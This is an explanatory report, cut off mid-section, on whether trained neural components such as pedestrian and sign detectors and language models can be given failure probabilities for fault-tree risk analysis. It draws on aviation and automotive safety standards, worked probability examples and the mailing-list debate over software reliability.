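# Can Learned Neural Components Be Given Failure Rates for System Risk Analysis?

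## How risk analysis uses failure rates, and why learned components are in question

Probabilistic risk analysis is a set of methods for estimating how often an engineered system will cause harm. The analyst divides the system into parts, estimates how often each part fails, and combines the estimates according to how the parts fit together. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) traces the best-known method, the fault tree, to a 1961 analysis of a missile launch control system. The first large-scale application came in 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study. Its analysts broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller events, gave each event a probability, and combined these to calculate the probability of the catastrophic failure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study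 as a landmark. The aerospace and chemical industries later refined its methods.

Those early analyses covered parts like pumps, valves and relays. Many systems now also contain learned components, such as a camera unit that finds pedestrians. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from a trained model, together with the processing that prepares the model's inputs and interprets its outputs. Its developers can usually report how often it erred in tests, and an analyst could enter that number where a valve's failure rate would go. Whether this is legitimate depends on what the numbers in a risk analysis mean.

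### Hazards, demands and failures

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a car heading for a pedestrian without braking. A failure happens to a part of the system. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part "no longer functions as intended", including both loss of function and malfunction. A brake has failed if it does not engage when needed or if it engages on an empty motorway, but the two failures lead to different hazards.

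A demand is an occasion on which a component has to do its job, such as a fire for a fire pump or a pedestrian encounter for a pedestrian detector. A component's failure probability is the chance that it fails on a demand. The figure means little unless the analyst also states the kind of demand and the conditions, as in "0.001 per pedestrian encounter, in daylight, on dry roads". A failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour, per mile or per another unit of exposure. To convert a probability per demand into a rate per year, an analyst needs to know how many demands occur in a year.

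*Concepts and Requirements*, a Norwegian course text on safety equipment, has an example that uses both kinds of figure. A fire pump fails to start in 2% of fires. Once running, it breaks down at a rate of 0.01 per hour, so it has roughly a 3% chance of breaking down during an average fire, which lasts three hours. In total, the pump fails in about 5% of fires. If a fire breaks out once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year, the site can expect 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 uncontrolled fires a year, or one every 400 years.

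Analysts often calculate a hardware component's failure probability from its failure rate and maintenance schedule. In Jahanian's example, a valve develops hidden faults at a rate of 1.5 per million hours and is tested once a year. A fault can go undiscovered for up to a year, and the probability that the valve is out of action at a given moment averages about 0.0066. Testing it twice a year would roughly halve that probability. The calculation assumes that a working part breaks at an unpredictable moment and stays broken until someone discovers the fault.

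### A fault tree for an automatic brake

A fault tree is a diagram with a hazard at the top, broken down into combinations of component failures joined by AND and OR gates. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events directly below it occur, while the event above an OR gate occurs if any one of them does.

Take an invented car with a camera-based pedestrian detector, a simpler backup sensor, and brakes. The hazard is that the car does not brake for a pedestrian, and the demand is one encounter with a pedestrian in its path. This happens if the detector misses the pedestrian AND the backup misses too, OR if the brakes fail. Suppose that the detector misses in 0.001 of encounters, the backup in 0.01, and that the brakes fail in 0.000001. Then the probability of the hazard is:

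(0.001 × 0.01) + 0.000001 = 0.000011 per encounter

That is 11 in a million, or about one encounter in 91,000. The analyst multiplies at the AND gate and adds at the OR gate. The addition double-counts encounters in which both sensors miss and the brakes also fail, but these are only one in a hundred billion, and Jahanian notes that plain addition never underestimates the total. The multiplication holds only if the failures are independent, meaning that the backup is no more likely to miss a pedestrian the detector has missed than any other. Otherwise, the analyst has to replace 0.01 with the backup's failure probability in encounters where the detector has missed.

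Engineers can use such a tree to see which improvements would lower the total most. The joint miss accounts for 0.00001 of the 0.000011 total, so halving the detector's failure probability would bring the total down to 0.000006, while perfect brakes would bring it down only to 0.00001. Engineers can also work backwards from a target. If the car may fail to brake in at most 0.000002 of encounters, and brake failures account for half of that, the two sensors may both miss the pedestrian in at most 0.000001. With the backup unchanged, the detector may then miss at most 0.0001 of pedestrians, a tenth of what it misses now.

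Aircraft designers set failure budgets this way. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyzes an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft, in which a neural network looks for No Entry signs in images from a forward camera. The safety assessment allows the proximity alert to be lost at most 0.001 times per flight hour. A fault tree allocates a share of 0.0004 per flight to missed signs, which falls to 0.0002 after accounting for an average of two signs per flight and a four-hour flight. The network and its supporting software must stay within that final limit.

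An error in one part's failure rate also carries through to the top of the tree. If the car's detector actually misses 0.01 of pedestrians rather than the assumed 0.001, the hazard is about nine times as likely as the tree shows, and the error can't be detected from the calculation alone.

### Random and systematic failure

Safety engineers classify failures by their origin. Random failures come from physical wear or breakage, such as a split hose or a corroded contact. No one can predict when a particular hose will fail, but a manufacturer with thousands of hoses in service can say how many fail per million hours.

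A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification or design and recurs whenever the same triggering conditions recur. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on occupational safety, lists typical triggers, including a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition, and incomplete or incorrect sensor data. Suppose a braking program divides by the car's speed and crashes when the speed sensor reads zero. It will crash at every zero reading, in every car that runs it. Replacing the program with an identical copy would not fix this, as replacing a split hose with an identical new one would fix the hose. This is why *Concepts and Requirements* includes in its definition that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures can remove a systematic failure.

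### Failure rates for hardware, assurance levels for software

Aviation is the clearest example of how regulators have applied this distinction. The FAA grades hazards by severity, from "minor", which may mean a slightly higher workload for the crew, to "catastrophic", which means multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. It sets stricter limits on how often more severe hazards can occur. The limit for a catastrophic hazard is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour.

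British regulators in the Concorde era estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore allowed one such accident per ten million hours. Assuming that an aircraft had no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, they divided this allowance equally, which limited each condition to one occurrence per billion flight hours. The FAA still uses this limit, but wants the numbers applied only to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard and acknowledges that data on component failures are seldom precise. It also rejects any design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

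According to Pai, engineers have allocated these numerical budgets only to hardware, and the guidelines for aircraft software deliberately avoid the notion of failure probability. Software instead receives an assurance level, which sets how rigorously a component must be developed based on how severe its failure would be. Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) describes the scheme in DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the industry's guidelines. It had five levels, A to E, and for each of the first four, developers had to meet a number of objectives, such as reviews, tests, and documents that trace each requirement to the code. The table lists Rushby's counts of objectives beside the FAA's limits.

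| Severity of the hazard | Approximate limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 0.000000001 | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | 0.0000001 | B | 65 |
| Major | 0.00001 | C | 57 |
| Minor | 0.001 | D | 28 |

The reasons for treating software differently are partly practical. A count of failures across a fleet gives a usable rate for hoses because hoses go on splitting at about the same pace. A programmer who learns of a bug corrects it, and the count then describes a program that no longer exists. Nor can testers simply try everything. The FAA observes that for complex, integrated systems exhaustive testing may be impossible, because no one can determine all the states of the system, or impractical, because there would be too many tests. So regulators look at how carefully the developers worked. (Pilots are in a similar position: the FAA does not consider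 it feasible to put probabilities on crew errors either.)

Rushby calls this arrangement a conundrum because the hazards have tolerable rates of occurrence, while the software objectives are all about correctness. It is unclear why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate. Engineers still dispute whether software can have a failure probability at all.

The car industry makes much the same division. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the main international standard for automotive electronics, has four integrity levels, from A, the least stringent, to D, which determine which of its requirements apply. The base failure rate used as an input to safety analysis in the standard is the rate of a hardware element. ISO adapted the standard from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics that already had this split. A rarely used safety function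 needs a failure probability below 0.0001 per demand to reach the top level under IEC 61508, and engineers calculate that probability from hardware data. The requirements for systematic failures are qualitative, with closer examination of the design and test procedures at higher levels. The guidance in IEC (2010) likewise has probability calculations for hardware and integrity tables for software.

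### Why learned components fit neither scheme

The main cases in this report are three learned components: an image detector, a reward model and a safety filter. An image detector, such as the pedestrian detector or the No Entry sign detector, finds objects of a given kind in camera pictures. A reward model scores another model's outputs while that model is being trained, and the training favours outputs with high scores. A safety filter is a classifier that checks messages going into or coming out of an AI system and blocks those it classes as dangerous. A demand on a reward model is one output to score, and a demand on a filter is one message to check.

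All three are like ordinary software in that they do not wear out, every copy is the same, and a model that has stopped learning gives the same answer to exactly the same input. Pai concludes that such a model's errors are systematic, which would seem to be reason enough to use assurance levels.

Assurance works by comparing a program with written requirements, which a learned component largely lacks. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a set of training examples takes the place of the written specification, and it is always incomplete because no one can collect an example of every possible input. Inspecting the code does not help much either, because the behaviour comes from the data. The report mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that had come to rely on snow in the background, although nobody had written any code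 about snow. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, call the traditional methods, which rely on design documents or code, ill-suited to such components for this reason.

Learned components also err often enough for testers to count the errors. The National Academies found that they have significant error rates, partly because cameras and other sensors capture only part of the scene and partly because the models are statistical. A developer of conventional flight software can fix a known error, whereas the developer of an image detector knows that it will miss some pedestrians but cannot predict which. A failure probability therefore seems a natural way to describe learned components, more so than it was for conventional programs. Pai expects aviation rules to require both an assurance level and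 a numerical target for learned components, but the guidance Pai reviewed does not explain how to turn the target into a requirement that a developer could test.

The numbers are also in serious doubt. The National Academies judged that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because the statistical assumptions behind them discount rare events and a low average error can hide poor performance in unusual conditions. Analysts cannot check some of these assumptions before the system is in use. Jackson and colleagues question an earlier step, in which analysts list the ways a part may fail. Classical risk analysis assumes that this is possible, but a large language model in an open-ended setting can fail in ways that disguise the error. Their paper is about the risk that the most advanced AI systems pose to society. The objection applies more strongly to a reward model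 that judges whether an essay is honest than to a sign detector, where a missed sign is easy to describe.

### Five premises behind a component's figure

When an analyst enters 0.001 for the detector in the fault tree, the calculation depends on five premises, all of them necessary. The same premises apply equally to a reward model or a filter.

1. Failure has a definition that lets testers count it and tie it to a hazard. For the car, they must be able to say which misses would leave it too little time to brake.
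2. Demands follow a distribution. Pedestrian encounters come in some mix of distances, lighting, weather and clothing, and "0.001 of encounters" refers to that mix.
3. Testers can estimate the figure tightly enough for the decision at hand. If the evidence cannot separate 0.001 from 0.01, the total is uncertain by a factor of about nine.
4. The figure holds in the context of use, meaning the particular conditions in which the component is working. A passenger in the rain at night needs the figure for rain at night.
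5. The figure combines with the others in the tree through known dependence. The analyst knows how often the backup misses the very pedestrians whom the detector has missed.

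## What counts as a failure of a learned component

As a car approaches a pedestrian, its camera takes many pictures of them. A detector may miss the pedestrian in one picture and find them in the next, while the car still has plenty of room to brake. Testers who count every miss as a failure will record many more failures than testers who count only the pedestrians for whom the car brakes too late. The first premise is that testers have a rule for what counts as a failure, and that the rule ties failures to a hazard.

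### Wrong outputs, failures and hazards

In the fault tree's car example, the detector gives a wrong output when it misses a pedestrian in one picture. A component failure occurs when the detector and the software that combines its outputs from successive pictures do not report the pedestrian in time to brake. A system failure occurs when the automatic brake as a whole does not act, for instance because the backup sensor also missed the pedestrian. The hazard is the car heading for the pedestrian without braking. A system failure need not lead to this hazard, since the driver may already be braking.

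Many wrong outputs have no consequences, for reasons that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) describe for computers in general in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. The system may have redundancy that catches the wrong value, or it may overwrite the value before anything uses it. If the value leaves the component, the component has failed, but for the larger system this is only a fault, which may or may not make the system fail.

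Fields define "error" and "failure" differently. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) calls a classifier's wrong answer an error and reserves "failure" for a complete loss of the ability to do the job. By that definition, a detector that misses one pedestrian and finds the next has not failed, so the definition is of little use in a fault tree where the demand is a single encounter. The FAA uses "error" for people's mistakes, such as a wrong requirement or a mechanic's slip, and does not count these as failures, even when they cause a failure.

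A hazard can also arise when every part works as its designers intended. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) therefore distinguishes malfunctions from "functional insufficiencies", where the function is not good enough for the situation. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of a perception module that misidentifies objects under certain conditions with no hardware fault. The usual safety analysis may even have classed the module as too harmless to need an integrity level.

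*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) works through such a case, in which a pedestrian is hidden behind a parked vehicle. The insufficiency is that the car cannot predict what hidden pedestrians will do, and the triggering condition is a pedestrian in the hidden area. A detector that reports everyone in view has not failed by any ordinary definition, so an analyst whose tree contains only the detector's misses will leave this hazard out.

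### Why accuracy and recall are not failure probabilities

Developers usually describe a detector by statistics that do not refer to hazards. The simplest is accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. If 100 of 10,000 test pictures contain a pedestrian, a detector that never reports anyone is 99% accurate but fails on every demand.

Recall is the share of the pedestrians present that the detector finds, so pictures without pedestrians do not raise it. However, testers commonly measure it per picture, which counts a person 200 metres away as much as one 15 metres away. A recall of 0.9 could mean that the detector misses every pedestrian briefly, or that it misses one pedestrian in ten the whole time.

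Average precision is further from a failure probability. A detector draws a box around each object and gives it a confidence score, and the developer chooses a cut-off score above which a box counts as a detection. Precision is the share of these detections that are right. With a lower cut-off, the detector finds more objects but usually produces more false alarms. Average precision summarises this trade-off over all cut-offs, although the finished system will use only one. Someone also has to decide how much a box must overlap the annotator's box to count as right.

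*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how a developer might set a performance requirement for a stop-sign detector. The car needs the detector to find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and rarely make false detections. Hawkins combines these needs in one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 (the "mean" is an average over kinds of object). The developer must then justify separately that 0.90 satisfies all three needs. This is difficult because a detector that misses signs can still reach 0.90 if it raises very few false alarms.

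A statistic becomes a failure probability only after someone has defined the demand, the tolerance and the consequence. In the stop sign example, the demand might be one approach to one sign. The tolerance might be the shortest distance from the sign at which detection still counts, together with the largest acceptable error in the sign's estimated position. The consequence might be that the car enters the junction without stopping.

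### From a safety objective to a miss probability per image

Pai makes these choices explicitly for the aircraft emergency braking system. The demand is a taxiing aircraft's approach to a No Entry sign. The component fails if it does not confirm the sign in time for the aircraft to stop. The consequence is that the crew gets no alert and may enter a prohibited area. Because the alert only backs up the pilots' own lookout for signs, the safety assessment grades this consequence as minor, which leads to the limit of 0.001 per flight hour.

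An earlier analysis classed a missed sign as a loss of the alert, as if the equipment had stopped working. Pai first reclassifies it as a malfunction, since the alert can fail to sound while every device is running normally, but leaves the limit unchanged.

The fault tree's allowance for missed signs, 0.0004 per flight, is halved to 0.0002 because there are two signs per flight on average. Pai describes the result as a limit per flight or per taxi operation, but the halving makes sense only if the limit applies to each sign.

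The next step is to work out how many images the network can examine. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the network has to find the sign from at most 85 metres away. A pilot who takes three seconds to react covers 46 metres in that time, and braking takes another 20 metres. This leaves about 19 metres, or a little over a second, for detection. In Pai's example, the network examines 12 images in its detection window.

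The software after the network counts the images in which it found the sign and confirms the sign if there are enough of them. Pai sets the threshold at six, in any order. The component therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more of the 12 images. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses in different images are independent, then:

P(sign missed) = sum over i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

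Here i is the number of missed images, and C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 they are. The result reaches the limit of 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin by requiring p to be at most 0.1. At p = 0.1, the formula gives about 0.00005, a quarter of the limit. On these assumptions, a component that may miss only one sign in 5,000 can use a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten.

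The figure of 0.1 depends on the design as much as on the hazard. If the software required seven detections instead of six, the network would have to fail less often, and if it required only five, the network could fail more often. Pai's candidate values for p run from about 0.087 to 0.177. The earlier study used a cruder formula and allowed 0.19 with five detections required. By Pai's formula, such a component would miss about 0.0004 of signs, twice the limit.

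The derivation covers only missed signs. Pai assumes that the camera works and that nothing in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign, and acknowledges that leaving out false alarms makes the requirements too optimistic.

### When misses cluster

The formula treats the 12 images as independent, like tosses of a biased coin. Pai admits that they are not, because they come from one camera in quick succession and a fixed network responds to similar images in similar ways. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next.

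Pai does not calculate how this affects the result, but the calculation is simple. Each row of the table describes a network that misses the sign in exactly 10% of images overall.

| How the misses fall | Probability of missing a sign | Compared with the limit of 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in every image | 0.00005 | A quarter |
| In one approach out of 100, glare causes misses in 90% of images; elsewhere misses are independent | 0.01 | 50 times |
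| In each approach, the network finds the sign in all 12 images or in none | 0.1 | 500 times |

All three networks would pass a test that required a recall of 0.9 per image. Even if the network never missed a sign in good light, glare as bad as that in the second row could affect no more than about one approach in 5,000.

Pai defends the formula on the grounds that it only sets the requirements. Testers must verify the finished component on realistic image sequences against all of them, including the limit of 0.0002 for the component as a whole. Any clustering of misses will then show up in the results. But Pai also argues that the requirements meet the safety objective by construction, which is true of the requirement on single images only if misses are independent. The safety argument therefore has to be based on the limit for whole signs, and the limit for single images is a design target.

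The difference affects how much testing is needed. Pai calculates that developers need at least 26,393 independent images to check the network's miss probability closely enough. About 2,200 approaches with 12 images each would supply that many images, but the images would not be independent. A component exactly at the limit would be expected to miss less than one sign in 2,200 approaches, so such a test could hardly distinguish a good component from one that misses signs several times too often. The stop-sign requirement in Hawkins has the same problem. A detector could miss one sign in 20 for the entire approach, detect the others in every frame, and still meet the target of 95% of frames.

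### Late detections and disputed labels

A detector that finds a pedestrian too late has failed, even if it identifies the pedestrian correctly. Avižienis and colleagues call this a timing failure, as opposed to a content failure. Whether a detection is too late depends on the rest of the car. Suppose the brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. The car stops in about 21 metres from 50 km/h and in about 9 metres from 30 km/h. A detection at 15 metres is therefore a failure at 50 km/h and a success at 30 km/h, although the picture and the detector's output may be identical. To score the detector, testers need the speed, the distance and an assumption about the road surface as well as the labelled pictures.

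Even at 50 km/h, the late detection would slow the car to about 32 km/h before it hit the pedestrian, making a death much less likely. A single failure probability does not distinguish this case from no detection at all, but an analyst can enter "late" and "never" as separate events with different consequences. *When and How Severely* (2026), a study of driving models under sensor noise, sorts failures into six bands of severity for a similar reason. Two kinds of disturbance can produce the same average error in the car's path but carry different risks if one causes mostly mild failures and the other mostly severe ones.

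Testers usually decide whether an output is wrong by comparing it with a human annotator's label. Annotators disagree about blurred shapes, reflections and half-hidden figures, which makes their labels a less reliable standard in those cases. Hawkins notes that manual labelling is error-prone when an image is ambiguous, and that errors become more likely as the labelling team grows. Written rules settle some cases. In Hawkins's example, annotators must draw a box around the whole sign even when something covers part of it, and reviewers check random samples of their work.

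Rules cannot settle every case. Suppose a detector misses ten of 1,000 labelled pedestrians in a test, and annotators disagree about whether six of those ten are people. The failure probability is 0.01 if all six count and about 0.004 if none do, and more data of the same kind would not narrow the range. Considering the hazard helps analysts judge which disputes matter. They can ignore a dispute over the exact edge of a bounding box if the car would brake for either version. If the dispute is over whether a shape is a child or a bin, a cautious analyst would count it as a child or carry both probabilities through the tree.

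### A language model with three failure rates

People may disagree about what a language model was supposed to do. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) shows how much the definition of failure can change the result. Broadwater ran 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark organised by kinds of risk, 100 times each on two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Both models ran at temperature zero, the setting meant to make their answers least random. Another language model then labelled each model's 9,000 responses.

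Broadwater calculated the expected number of incidents per 100,000 queries under three definitions of an incident. The strict definition counts only harmful responses. The medium one adds responses that do not clearly refuse a harmful request, and the broad one also adds gibberish.

| Definition of failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Medium | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
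| Broad | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

GPT-OSS has six times as many incidents under the broad definition as under the strict one, because it produced gibberish in 6.1% of responses. Gemma produced no gibberish, but in 14.1% of responses it neither refused clearly nor gave outright harmful help. Gemma is 2.5 to 11 times worse than GPT-OSS, depending on the definition.

The labelling rules matter as much as the three headings. Broadwater counts any response to a harmful request as a non-refusal unless it refuses explicitly, even if its content is safe. Some of the responses in Gemma's 14.1% may therefore have been safe. Broadwater checked 100 labels by hand and recommends a closer audit of the boundary between refusals and non-refusals, since the results are particularly sensitive to it. The figures per 100,000 queries also apply only to queries like the 90 test prompts, which came from a safety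 benchmark, and not to ordinary conversations.

The same models had scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 in a conventional benchmark run with three responses per prompt. Broadwater attributes the difference to repeated sampling, which can reveal failures that a short test happens to miss. But running a prompt more often does not raise its expected average failure rate. Under Broadwater's conversion from labels to scores, Gemma's label rates would give a score of about 0.88, not 0.978. The two runs more likely scored similar responses differently, in which case this gap too comes from what counted as a failure.

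Which of the three definitions fits best depends on the hazard. If the hazard is that a user obtains instructions for a weapon, gibberish is harmless and the strict definition is close to what the analyst needs. But gibberish may be the most dangerous output from a model that relays alarms to a hospital ward.

### Defining failure from the hazard downward

The usual definition of failure assumes that someone can say what correct service would have been. Learned components mostly have no specification of correct service. A reward model's score, for example, is wrong only relative to a judgement that someone has to supply. A critic could conclude that there is no standard by which such components can fail, and that any failure probability reflects only the tester's preferences.

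Risk analysis requires knowing which outputs would contribute to a given hazard, not a complete specification. An analyst can identify those outputs by working down from the system level. Hawkins starts with the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles and divides it by the number the car is likely to meet, which gives a permitted miss probability per sign. The frame rate and the decision software then determine how many frames must contain a detection, and the car's top speed and worst-case braking determine the distance at which it must detect the sign. Hawkins gives no figures for the steps before the final requirement of 95% of frames, but none of those steps requires a definition of a stop sign that covers every possible picture. Pai's derivation also works down from the system level.

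This answers the objection for sign detectors and, in part, for language models. An analyst doesn't have to specify a good answer to every question before asking how often a model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent. Experts may dispute borderline cases, but the analyst can report the figure with and without those cases.

The method requires the analyst to already understand how the component's errors lead to the hazard, a condition that Kaindl and Kramer state in passing. The path from error to hazard is short when a car fails to recognize a stop sign. It is much less clear when a model gives thousands of people slightly bad financial advice and no single answer causes the loss, or when nobody has thought to list the harm. A figure for the listed hazards may be sound, but it does not include these harms, so an analyst who presents it as the failure probability of the whole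 model understates the risk.

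## Whether a fixed network can have a failure probability

Even if testers agree on what counts as a failure and count the failures, some software engineers would still refuse to call the result a probability. In a frozen network, the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) no longer change, so the same inputs always produce the same errors unless the outputs involve a random draw. A defender of the second premise, that demands follow a distribution, therefore has to explain what the source of chance is.

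### The argument from determinism

Engineers raised this objection to ordinary software decades ago. It has three steps:

1. A program that never changes has only systematic faults.
2. Systematic faults do not cause failures at random.
3. Probability applies only to random events.

It follows that such a program has no failure probability. Tudor (2015) wrote in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a message to the System Safety mailing list, that software "either works [in the context of use] or it doesn't". Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue at length that an engineer who asks for a program's reliability should expect the answer 1 or 0, because software has none of the physical failure mechanisms behind hardware statistics.

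The first step holds for a frozen network, as Pai accepts in analysing the sign detector. But the argument uses "random" in one sense in the second step and in another in the third. How a coin lands depends on how someone throws it, and a hose splits when the pressure exceeds what the rubber can bear. Engineers give these events probabilities, even though they have causes, because nobody knows the details in advance. If only uncaused events could have probabilities, hardware would have no failure rates, yet Daniels and Tudor accept that it does. If "random" instead means only that nobody can predict the event, systematic faults can cause random failures, and the second step is false.

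Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, traces the mistake to an old idea that probability is inherent in an object. Statisticians now assign probabilities to events, and commonly interpret them as either long-run proportions or degrees of belief. Either way, a failure probability measures how often, or how confidently, to expect a failure under stated conditions.

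### Randomness in the inputs

Bev Littlewood, a software engineering professor who first published on the subject in 1973, answered the objection on the same mailing list. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Littlewood (2015) agreed that software failures are systematic, but argued that it is uncertain which inputs will arrive and when one of them will trigger a failure. Tudor conceded that the environment is random but insisted that the software is not. Littlewood replied that the random environment was the whole point, because it makes the program encounter its faults, and therefore fail, at random.

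The probability distribution of the inputs that a component meets in use is its operational profile, a term that John Musa of Bell Laboratories helped to establish in software engineering. Pai uses such a distribution to define the failure probability of a trained model:

failure probability = sum over all inputs x of P(x) × w(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that a demand brings input x, and w(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a frozen network, w is fixed, so all the randomness comes from P.

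The table shows an invented case in which the same pedestrian detector is used in two towns. The detector can receive only five images, and it gets three right and two wrong.

| Image | w(x) | P(x) in a dry town | P(x) in a rainy town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult by day | 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Adult at night | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Child by day | 0 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| Adult under an umbrella | 1 | 0.004 | 0.200 |
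| Adult pushing a bicycle | 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| **Failure probability** | | **0.005** | **0.205** |

The detector is 41 times as likely to fail in the rainy town, although it gives the same answer for each image in both towns. Its failure probability in each town differs from the share of images it gets wrong, which is two in five. Tudor's "1 or 0" is correct only when someone already knows which image comes next. For example, the failure probability is 1 if the next image is known to be the umbrella image.

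A phrase like "the detector's failure probability" is therefore shorthand for a property of the detector and a profile together. Ladkin makes the same point with the example of a company that sells fair coins it has tested indoors in summer. A customer who plans to toss them on winter evenings in a windy beer garden can reasonably ask whether the results still apply, because the company can vouch only for tosses made under its test conditions.

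### When demands behave like coin tosses

A profile is enough to define an average failure probability, but the usual calculations from test results also require that the probability is the same on every demand and that the outcome of one demand does not affect the chance of failure on the next. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *Letter to the Editor*, name these as the two assumptions of a Bernoulli process, the mathematical model of repeated coin tosses.

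The successes and failures of a deterministic program can form a Bernoulli process. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, a 2017 book chapter by Ladkin, describes an urn with one ball for each past run of a program. Each ball is labelled with the number of the input and is white if the program succeeded or black if it failed. Because the program is deterministic, the same input always goes with the same colour. But repeatedly drawing a ball, putting it back and stirring the urn is a Bernoulli process.

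Daniels and Tudor argue against the assumptions with two examples. One program counts its own runs and fails when the count exceeds 65,535, so it would pass 65,535 tests in a row and fail the next. Another cannot handle 29 February, so if it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Ladkin answers that the first program carries information over from one run to the next, so its runs are not independent trials unless the tester resets it each time. Littlewood and Strigini call the second case a textbook mistake because the tester sampled the wrong dates.

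Both answers are sound, but they leave a lot of work to the tester. An image detector that handles each image separately has no counter to overflow, but the software that combines its outputs carries information from one image to the next. A language model's reply also depends on the conversation so far. For components that depend on earlier inputs, a demand has to be a whole encounter or conversation that begins from a known state.

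The profile is harder to establish. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, require future inputs to have the same distribution as the recorded ones. They describe software with a hidden maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its critical job. If a rare combination of inputs that never occurred in the records switches that mode on, the records are no guide to future failures. By the formula, an unrecorded input with a probability of 0.00001 adds at most 0.00001 to the failure probability, provided that the software recovers before the next demand. An addition of 0.00001 is negligible if the target is 0.001, but it is 10,000 times the entire target if the target is one in a billion.

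No one can write out the full sum for a camera, since practically no image recurs exactly. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a similar problem with operating systems, where each complete sequence of inputs is likely to occur once or never. They do not see how anyone could show that the future will match such a record. A tester of image detectors has to rely instead on a fair sample from a reasonably stable source of demands. Pedestrian encounters in one city over one year may come close to being such a source.

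Other settings do not. E. Douglas Jensen, who had worked on military systems for decades, objected on the mailing list that software failures in combat are interdependent and competitive, and that modelling them as random processes is generally infeasible. Littlewood replied that a random process is simply one that is "uncertain in time". His reply defends the concept but does not supply the probabilities. The same difficulty arises for a safety filter whose users search for messages it will let through.

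The method has worked where conditions were favourable. Littlewood and Strigini cite the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. The requirement was that it fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. Demands on a reactor's protection system may be a year apart, so one is unlikely to affect the next. The sign detector on the taxiing aircraft receives its images much closer together, 12 of them in little more than a second.

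### Pai's question about the European regulator

In August 2023, Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, told the mailing list that two industry committees jointly drafting guidance on machine learning in aircraft had begun to debate whether a trained model has failure modes and failure rates. Opinion was split, as it had been over conventional software. Pai also suggested that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was contradicting itself. An EASA concept paper accepted failure modes and failure rates for learned models, but the agency's position, according to Pai, was that software has neither. Pai asked the list for opinions and arguments but seems to have received no reply.

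The charge is hard to rebut on principle. Jones (2019) had told the same list in *Failure Modes in ML* that machine-learned models "are essentially programs". The formula works for any program, whether a person wrote it or an algorithm trained it, so anyone who uses it to give a frozen network a failure probability must accept that conventional software has one too.

EASA could still defend treating them differently in practice. DO-178C, the 2011 edition of the guidelines for aircraft software, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from features of a program's development. The reason, in a passage that Daniels and Tudor quote, is that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". This objection concerns the quality of the predictions, and a failure rate can exist even if nobody can predict it well. Littlewood suspects that engineers could measure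 the reliability of flight software but know that the result would fall far short of the levels aviation needs. The requirement for the No Entry sign detector is much looser, at one missed sign in 5,000, and testing can demonstrate a rate of that size. A regulator could consistently ask for failure rates where testers can measure them and rely on assurance levels elsewhere, but that is different from denying that software has failure rates at all.

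Engineers have not settled whether a fixed network can have a failure probability. Ladkin (2024), one of the main defenders of statistical techniques, writes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that they could in theory be used on trained networks but are "controversial at time of writing" for safety-related software.

### Sampled outputs and training runs

Randomness comes from the inputs, from training, and sometimes from sampling the model's outputs. People often confuse these three sources, although each leads to a different kind of failure probability.

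A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The only change the formula needs is to let w(x) be the chance of a wrong answer to input x, instead of 0 or 1.

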